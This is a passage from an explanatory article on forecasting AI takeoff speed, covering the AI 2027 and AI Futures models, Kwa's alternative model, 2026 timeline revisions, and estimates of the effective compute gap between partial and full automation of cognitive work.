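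The forecast behind the scenario starts with a "superhuman coder". This is an AI as productive as a company whose programmers all match its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. Further milestones lead from there to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated two things:

1. The human-only time, which is how long the step would take if only today's human researchers worked on it.
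2. The speed-up that AI would give to research at the start and end of the step.

They then simulated the step with the speed-up rising from the first value to the second. For example, a step might need four years of human-only work, with AI making research 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. The step would take almost ten months at the lower speed and about two at the higher speed. It would take about five months if the speed-up grew by a steady percentage with each unit of progress.

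Some of the human-only times depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The forecasters described this with a parameter *r*, which works like the one in Davidson's model. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research effort as the doubling before it. Once AI does all the research, however, each doubling also makes research twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

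*b* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is greater than one, *b* is less than one and progress accelerates even if the company gets no more chips. The AI 2027 forecast used values of *r* between 1.56 and 2.77, so each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. This number matters a great deal, but the forecasters had little evidence for it and derived it from their own estimate of how long the first step would take humans alone.

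The scenario also does not follow directly from the calculation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says the forecast helped space out the milestones but mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning. Moving the takeoff by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story.

### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which covers both when coding will be automated and the takeoff that follows. The model divides the future into three stages, in which AI first learns to do all the coding at an AI company, then acquires the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results.

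| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste and replace all human researchers in AI software |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
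| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The forecasters measure these gaps in standard deviations. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is nine above it.

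Top-Expert-Dominating AI is close to Davidson's end point for takeoff. An AI could master programming, and so qualify as an Automated Coder, before or after it reaches Davidson's starting point of 20% of paid cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project usually reports the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which ends later than Davidson's takeoff.

For the first stage, the forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. They guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have and convert it into the effective compute required. The model then simulates how quickly a leading company reaches that amount. Growth in chips and staff may slow, while help from AI speeds up research.

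The forecasters also think each doubling of the time horizon will probably be easier than the last. They argue that an AI able to beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must eventually speed up. If the horizon doubles every five months, it grows about a thousandfold in 50 months. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 50 months. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A steady trend at the faster pace seen since 2024, about four months per doubling, gave 2030.

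After the first stage, code is abundant but experiments still need scarce chips. Better coding therefore helps less and less, and the company gains more from choosing better experiments. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good the Automated Coder's taste already is, and how quickly taste improves. The forecasters based the rate of improvement in taste on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance on various other measures.

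### Acceleration from research taste alone

The third stage can take months, or stall until the company gets more chips. The outcome depends largely on whether better taste makes up for ideas getting harder to find. In what AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without gains from extra compute or better coding. This happens when *b* is less than one.

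Here is how long five doublings take, in months, if the first takes six:

| *b* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 45 |

At 0.7, even an endless series of doublings would take only 20 months, although the limits of intelligence would stop it. At 1.2, five doublings still make research 32 times as fast, but they take nearly four years.

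In the median run of December 2025, *b* was 1.2, so taste alone could not produce acceleration. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.79 in the notation of the AI 2027 forecast. The new model is less aggressive mainly because the forecasters used past data to estimate how quickly taste improves. They remained very uncertain, with *b* below one in 38% of simulations and 17% of simulations at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

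A company can still speed up when the condition fails, because it keeps buying chips and some coding gains remain. The AI 2027 forecast left out growth in compute, so its takeoffs tended to be either very fast or very slow. More of the new model's results fall in between.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that less than a year would pass between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. Lifland raised the second estimate more because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which could keep a takeoff going when software progress alone can't. Forecasters therefore have to adjust the model's results using their own judgement, as with GATE's predecessor.

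Short takeoffs in the model also tend to start earlier. If AI improves quickly at both coding and taste, it reaches the Automated Coder sooner and passes through the later stages faster. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. If automation comes late, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to work may waste most of it. A few efficiency improvements could then lead to an extremely fast takeoff.

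Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecast of when coding will be automated. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about any particular number.

### Why coding automation moved back five years

With median settings, the AI 2027 method put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks the delay down roughly as follows:

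| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Limited compute for experiments | 1 year |

The first change corrects the earlier model's failure to properly account for ideas getting harder to find. In that model, if AI made research twice as fast, software progress would also be twice as fast forever.

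The earlier model also overestimated the speed-up from AI that was only partway to automating coding. Suppose AI provides no speed-up today and a superhuman coder will make research 16 times as fast. The earlier model put the speed-up at 4 when AI was halfway to that coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The new model gives a much smaller speed-up at that point, because most of the gain comes near the end. A programming error accounted for about half of this difference.

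Most of the five-year delay therefore came from better modelling, and little from new observations about AI. Later observations point to a date between the two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR objected that changing one of them could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

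Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Software efficiency *S* improves at the rate

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks as *f* rises, so at 99% automation the same staff accomplish a hundred times as much. The exponents *α* and *ζ* describe how much extra labour and extra compute help, and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

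More labour alone doesn't speed up research much, because researchers still need chips for experiments. If *α* is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast.

The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Multiplying by the same factor again raises *f* to 88%, and a third time to 95%, but it never reaches 100%. Going from 20% of research tasks to 99% takes about four to eleven orders of magnitude more effective compute. This range measures something slightly different from Davidson's gap, because it covers only AI research and stops just short of full automation.

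Kwa assumes in his forecast that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026. With middle values for the model's parameters, reaching 99% takes another 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute starts out growing thirteenfold a year, because compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency fivefold. At that pace, reaching 99% would take a little under six years. In the simulations, automation speeds up this growth while scarcer ideas and slower growth in compute hold it back, and the median date is 2032.

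The date is fairly stable. Even with *β* at 0.9, near the pessimistic end of the range, it moves only to 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

This stability arises partly because Kwa does not model research taste separately. His model therefore can't produce the acceleration that makes some takeoffs in the AI Futures Model so fast. He regards his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and says takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. He also can't test the model properly on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

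### From time horizons to uplift

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged the weakness Kwa had criticised and added coding uplift and revenue as two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

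Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no benefit. Kokotajlo estimated from surveys, trials and colleagues' judgement that uplift was 2x in August 2026 and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. He expected an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of about 20x.

| Date | Uplift minus 1 | Uplift |
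|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| Mid-January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| Mid-June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| Mid-November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| Mid-April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| Late May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

The benefit has to grow 19-fold. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Other plausible figures change the date much less than the time-horizon parameter does. If the benefit doubles every three and a half months, the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027. If the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32x, as in the full model, it arrives in September 2028. If the uplift in August 2026 was 1.04x, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered possible, it arrives in spring 2030. The doubling time is the least reliable of the three figures because it depends on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

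Data from AI companies gives another reason to rely less on time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI that completes a long, tidy test problem may still fail at a much shorter job in a real company. Uplift reflects those failures, because an assistant that does real work badly doesn't speed anyone up.

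In the full model, the benefit grows somewhat faster as AI approaches the end of the list of coding tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, as in Kwa's model, but the curve levels off above 100%, so AI can do every task at some finite level of ability. Kwa thinks the usual ceiling of 105% looks arbitrary. Setting the ceiling above 100% matters because the remaining human work would otherwise limit the gain indefinitely.

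The revenue method links the leading AI company's sales to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Sales also depend on prices and on how many chips the company sets aside for customers, so they are a less direct sign of coding ability.

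Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. He chose the settings before seeing the results, which makes deliberate fitting unlikely. But the methods use the same projections of chips, staff and research progress, and he chose all the settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. The forecasters say they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

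The August revision also corrected the estimate of how quickly AI can improve itself. A better algorithm has little effect on a model's abilities until someone trains a model with it, and the earlier version left out the time this training takes. Including it lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. The change also partly answers the objection to Davidson's model that research speed can't double every few weeks if each improvement takes months to come into use.

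Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspects that real research has other unavoidable delays, so in a quarter of the simulations Halstead sets a minimum of six months for the step from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In three-quarters of the simulations, Halstead also sets a maximum of ten, five or two years for this step, because AI would probably speed up chip production if software progress stalled.

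### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, new evidence superseded the August forecasts. METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

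Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. A speedup of this size is also a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Kwa's model with *α* at 0.2, labour would have to increase about 14-fold to make software research 1.7 times as fast.

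The forecasters then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
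| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI that can match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Most of the remaining steps to full automation would then follow within about a year.

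February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. Very few of the model's runs predicted such an acceleration, so the date comes from unusual combinations of settings. The date moves later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, because the two figures together imply slower growth than was typical of the runs that matched only the November figure. The forecasters looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusions.

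In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple extrapolation to conclude that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without additional compute.

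The most important objection concerns the last part of takeoff. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. An AI that outperforms every AI researcher may still lack the data it needs to become an expert in other fields, and collecting that data could take years. The AI Futures Model provides little evidence against this objection, because it calculates general abilities from research abilities using a conversion its creators describe as very rough. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

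## How large the effective compute gap is

Nobody has measured the effective compute gap. Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) comes from indirect comparisons between AI systems, brains and jobs.

Davidson explains the gap with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood. Arithmetic went under long ago, while science and art are still on high ground. The area of each piece of land represents what people earn from that work, and the water level represents effective compute. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak. It is small if most paid work lies at about the same height.

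### An upper limit

The gap can be no larger than the difference in effective compute between AI that can't yet do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. In mid-2022, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson's median requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP, so the gap could be at most 11.5 OOMs. Davidson also thought that 300 times as much effective compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would still not be enough for 20% of cognitive work, which lowered the limit to 9 OOMs.

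The *Takeoff speeds report* gets a tighter limit on the gap from AI's economic value, which was doubling about every two years. The largest training runs grew tenfold in the same time, so each doubling in value corresponded to about one OOM of compute. Even if the AI of 2022 could have done 1% of cognitive work, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings, and therefore more than four OOMs. That would put the 20% mark above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and make the gap at most 7.5 OOMs.

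The guess about 10²⁷ FLOP was about right. Systems reached that level by late 2024, when they could do perhaps 1–10% of AI research tasks. The figure of 10³⁶ is the weak step in the argument. If full automation requires only 2 × 10³² FLOP, as the updated version of Davidson's model suggests, the gap is at most 5.3 OOMs by the same reasoning. But that version assumes that AI needs six OOMs to go from 1% of tasks to all of them, so it isn't independent evidence about the gap.

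### Comparisons between AI systems

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2 and algorithms perhaps three times as efficient, a difference of 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. People could try both models and see how much better GPT-3 was. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language-based tasks to doing all of them, which gives a gap of about five OOMs.

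The number two is the weak step, because it comes from an impression of what the models could do. The *Takeoff speeds report* warns that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares GPT-3 with GPT-4 instead, and concludes only that the gap is wider than the two orders of magnitude between them. It calls such considerations "hand-wavy".

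Another way to estimate the gap is to look at how widely tasks differ in difficulty. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of benchmarks and found that the easiest would pass 90% four or five OOMs before the hardest. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, more efficient training would reduce this to about three. Researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, so Davidson added two OOMs as a guess at how much more paid work varies. The total is again five.

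Some skills also need a kind of training that uses more compute. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. If AI could learn some jobs the way GPT-1 learned language, but others only the way AlphaStar learned its game, the gap would be more than four OOMs from this difference alone. Together with other differences between tasks, this makes a gap of eight OOMs plausible.

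Go suggests a much narrower gap. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's Go program 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range would take four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs. This underestimates the gap for all cognitive work, because a program can improve at Go without improving at other tasks, such as drafting a contract.

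### Brain size and intelligence

Studies of brain size and IQ suggest that a 10% larger brain adds around 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is the same as 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and 155. *Takeoff speeds report* treats this as enough to cross the gap.

The next step is to convert brain size into training compute. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute, or two OOMs. But a person with a bigger brain doesn't get more years of experience to learn from. If AI needs no extra data either, the gap is only one OOM. Measuring the gap from an IQ of 70 to 125 halves these figures, so the lowest estimate is half an OOM.

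This calculation extrapolates far beyond the range of living people. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts one standard deviation of human brain volume at about 12%, so a tenfold increase is around 20 standard deviations. The correlation may also exaggerate the effect of brain size, since ageing and harmful mutations can shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways.

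A more basic problem is that AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI may therefore do a fifth of paid work while still being very bad at things most people find easy, which makes the gap wider than the comparison with IQ implies.

Comparisons with animals do little to settle how large the gap is. The step from chimpanzee to human suggests one or two orders of magnitude. Rats have brains about a hundredth the size of ours, and according to *Takeoff speeds report*, they could conceivably do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. That would imply four to six orders of magnitude. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but nobody knows which animal, if any, corresponds to the ability to do 20% of human cognitive tasks.

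### Long tasks and partly automated jobs

Cotra's Bio Anchors report introduced the idea of a horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. A second's worth may be enough for predicting the next word in a sentence, but the results of a business decision may take months to appear. If AI could learn the first 20% of tasks with a horizon of ten seconds but needed a horizon of a month for the hardest ones, the hardest would take about 260,000 times as much training compute, a gap of over five OOMs.

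This assumes that AI has to learn long tasks from long experience. It might instead learn planning, writing and checking its work as separate skills, and then combine them. *Takeoff speeds report* calls the concept's usefulness debatable and gives it little weight unless full automation turns out to need an enormous amount of compute.

The difficulty of partly automating a job suggests the opposite. An AI that can write a presentation from a perfectly formatted plan saves little time if somebody has to spend all morning preparing the plan. Companies might therefore get little use from AI until it can do nearly the whole job.

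*Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with 100 basic tasks, in which each job involves 90 of them. Companies can start to automate a job only when AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it has to learn nearly 90 of the 100 before it becomes useful in most jobs. After learning about ten more, it can replace people completely. If the 100 tasks were spread evenly over six OOMs, nearly all of this change would happen within the last 0.7 OOMs.

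Programming is evidence against such an extreme case, since AI sped up software engineers well before it could replace them. But programmers can easily hand over one function or bug at a time, and other jobs may be harder to split up.

### How the evidence became a best guess of four

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each consideration a weight from one to five:

| Evidence | Suggested gap in OOMs | Weight |
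|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Tightens the upper limit to about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | 5 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | 5 | 3 |
| Long-horizon training | Over 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | 3 | 2 |
| Human brains | 2–3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |

Davidson gives no formula for combining them. But if we count "over 5" as 5, the weighted average of the five rows that suggest a specific size is 4.2. The difficulty of partial automation pulls this down a little, which makes four a reasonable summary, though he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight.

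The two kinds of evidence behind the average disagree. Comparisons between AI systems mostly suggest a gap of five OOMs or more, while comparisons between brains suggest two or three. Davidson thinks a gap below two OOMs would fit badly with how AI has improved so far, and one much above five would fit badly with how intelligence varies with brain size. Slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a slightly lower median of three to four OOMs.

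The estimate also depends on how much compute full automation needs. Davidson's best guess is two to three OOMs if it needs 10³⁰ FLOP, and five to six if it needs 10³⁸ or more. On this reasoning, the updated requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP would lower his best guess to about three.

The reviewer's objection to averaging minimum estimates and Kwa's range of four to eleven OOMs for AI research both point to a wider gap.

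### Skill gained per order of magnitude

Another way to judge the gap is by how much AI improves with each OOM, or tenfold increase, in effective compute. Greenblatt estimates that once AI is close to the best humans, each OOM improves it by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill in a profession, which he describes as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". The same OOM also allows three times as many copies, each running 25% faster.

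Part of the evidence comes from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 in AP calculus, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that the two models are 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart. In programming contests, OpenAI's o1 beat its preview version by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same amount. Each step took roughly ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

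Go suggests faster improvement, about two to four standard deviations per OOM, and brain size suggests about three to six. Greenblatt gives more weight to the exams and contests because they show how AI has actually progressed. But exams test a narrow part of a profession, so an AI that does well on the law school admission test may still be a poor lawyer.

We can use this estimate to calculate the effective compute gap between the median researcher at an AI company and the few best researchers. Greenblatt places the median researcher at a company 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of a field of two million people, and the few best 4.5 above it. The difference is three standard deviations, or 2.5 OOMs.

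Greenblatt also considers a model in which each OOM improves an AI's rank in its profession twentyfold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. He thinks this model may be more accurate around the level of top humans. The median employee would rank about 134,000th in the field and the best researchers about 7th, so going from one to the other would take 3.3 OOMs.

Either way, going from a typical AI researcher to an outstanding one could take up most of a four-OOM gap. This makes the brain comparison look optimistic. The range from an IQ of 45 to 155 is 7.3 standard deviations, which would take six OOMs at Greenblatt's rate instead of one or two. The range from 70 to 125 would take three. These conversions are rough because a standard deviation in the general population isn't the same as one within a profession.

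### How long the gap takes to cross

Greenblatt estimates that effective compute is currently growing about fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At that rate, closing a gap of one OOM takes 1 ÷ 1.18 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. Four OOMs take 3.4 years, and eight take 6.8. These times assume that AI does not speed up its own development.

Other measurements give different growth rates for effective compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become two to six times as efficient each year. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow 10- to 30-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If compute also grew fivefold a year, the highest estimate would mean 300-fold annual growth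 in effective compute.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Gap of 1 OOM | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 15-fold | 10 months | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 300-fold | 5 months | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

The width of the effective compute gap affects the length of takeoff more than the speed of crossing it does. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives an aggressive case, with a gap of one order of magnitude (OOM) crossed at two OOMs a year, and a conservative case, with a gap of eight OOMs crossed at half an OOM a year. Takeoff lasts six months in the aggressive case and 16 years in the conservative one. Width accounts for a factor of eight in this 32-fold difference, and speed for a factor of four.

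The bottom row of the table may also mislead. If we estimated that GPT-3's algorithms were 30 times as efficient as GPT-2's, instead of three times, algorithmic progress would look faster, but the two models would also be 3.5 OOMs apart instead of 2.5. A gap equal to two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would then be seven OOMs instead of five. Combining a high estimate of algorithmic progress with a gap calculated from a lower estimate will therefore make takeoff look too short.

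### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

These calculations treat effective compute as a single quantity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure the contribution of algorithms, by how much less compute a given capability takes or by how much more capability a given amount of compute yields. On the first measure, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But if new algorithms help large models more than small ones, the GPT-2 figure may be wrong for frontier models.

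An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the tested improvements made the transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other improvements still gave a total under 100 at small scale.

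The team then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extrapolating the trend gives 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. A better balance between model size and data multiplies the 2023 figure by 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The largest networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small error in the trend would change the result considerably. But the findings agree with the earlier work on LSTMs and transformers that Davidson's reviewer cited.

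If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline algorithm. They imagine developers training larger and larger transformers of the same modern design. The design's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A gap of four OOMs therefore has no clear meaning unless we specify which algorithms, at which scale, define an OOM.

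Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may also be a by-product of larger training runs, in which case it would slow when compute growth does. Fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute combines about fivefold growth in compute and threefold progress in algorithms. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept their pace, a gap of four OOMs would take 8.4 years to cross instead of 3.4. If algorithmic progress also slowed to half that pace, crossing the gap would take 17 years.

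Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, reached a similar conclusion by surveying the literature and running small tests. Three improvements that help at every scale made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer and related advances, which need a lot of compute to show their full value, raised efficiency 10- to 50-fold or more. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, though nearly all of the ones in the survey were the transformer and its derivatives.

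Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some support for Davidson. It found that half of the 36 innovations behind two well-known models would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight advanced chips.

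These results are compatible because an idea can start small and prove useful later. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the preprint behind Josephson's post, says that advances that need large amounts of compute may first appear in small experiments. Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight, though the most valuable ones could be in the half that needed more chips.

### What training compute leaves out

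Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they reason for longer, so their abilities no longer depend on training compute alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute, though these models cost much more to run. They don't include this gain in their own figures.

Reinforcement learning distorts the measure in a different way. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%, although Greenblatt's contest results suggest a gain of about one standard deviation. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of the total, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by nearly ten. Measuring skill gained per OOM of total compute while reinforcement learning is still a small share would therefore lead someone to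 seriously underestimate the compute needed to close the rest of the gap.

Effective compute also combines doing more tasks with doing the same tasks more cheaply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the two. Models that combine them imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Likewise, the 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 makes it possible to run a great many models like GPT-2, but none of them could plan an operation. Part of the measured growth in effective compute may therefore do little to close the gap.

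There may also be several gaps of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become excellent at research with checkable results but improve much more slowly at work where answers can't be checked quickly.

A new paradigm would complicate estimates of the gap the most. Suppose that doubling compute with a new method improved AI as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A gap of six OOMs on the old scale would then be two doublings, or 0.6 OOMs, on the new one. With the brain-like method Byrnes expects, the gap might not be finite on the old scale.

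In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". They also pointed out that effective compute depends on another measure of capability, because you have to decide when two models are equally good before you can compare the compute used to train them. Their website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default.

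The change is smaller than it looks, because their model still assumes that each OOM adds the same number of ECI points. At their estimate of 15 points a year and Greenblatt's 1.18 OOMs a year, each OOM adds about 13 points. A gap of four OOMs would be about 50 points, or two and a half times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Researchers can at least track the gap in ECI points, although the index misses whatever its benchmarks miss.

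### Whether today's systems are already inside the gap

If effective compute was about 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2024 and has grown fifteenfold a year, it is now around 2 × 10²⁹. Davidson originally put the 20% mark at 10³², which is 2.7 OOMs away. But if full automation requires 2 × 10³² FLOP and the gap is four OOMs, the 20% mark would be at 2 × 10²⁸, and AI would have passed it about a year ago. Full automation would then be three OOMs away, or about two and a half years at the current pace.

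For AI research, the lower figures fit the evidence better. Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026. The forecasters estimated that AI made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. By Davidson's formula, research output rises by that factor when AI automates between 16% and 41% of tasks. The true share may be higher, since progress usually increases less than proportionally with research effort.

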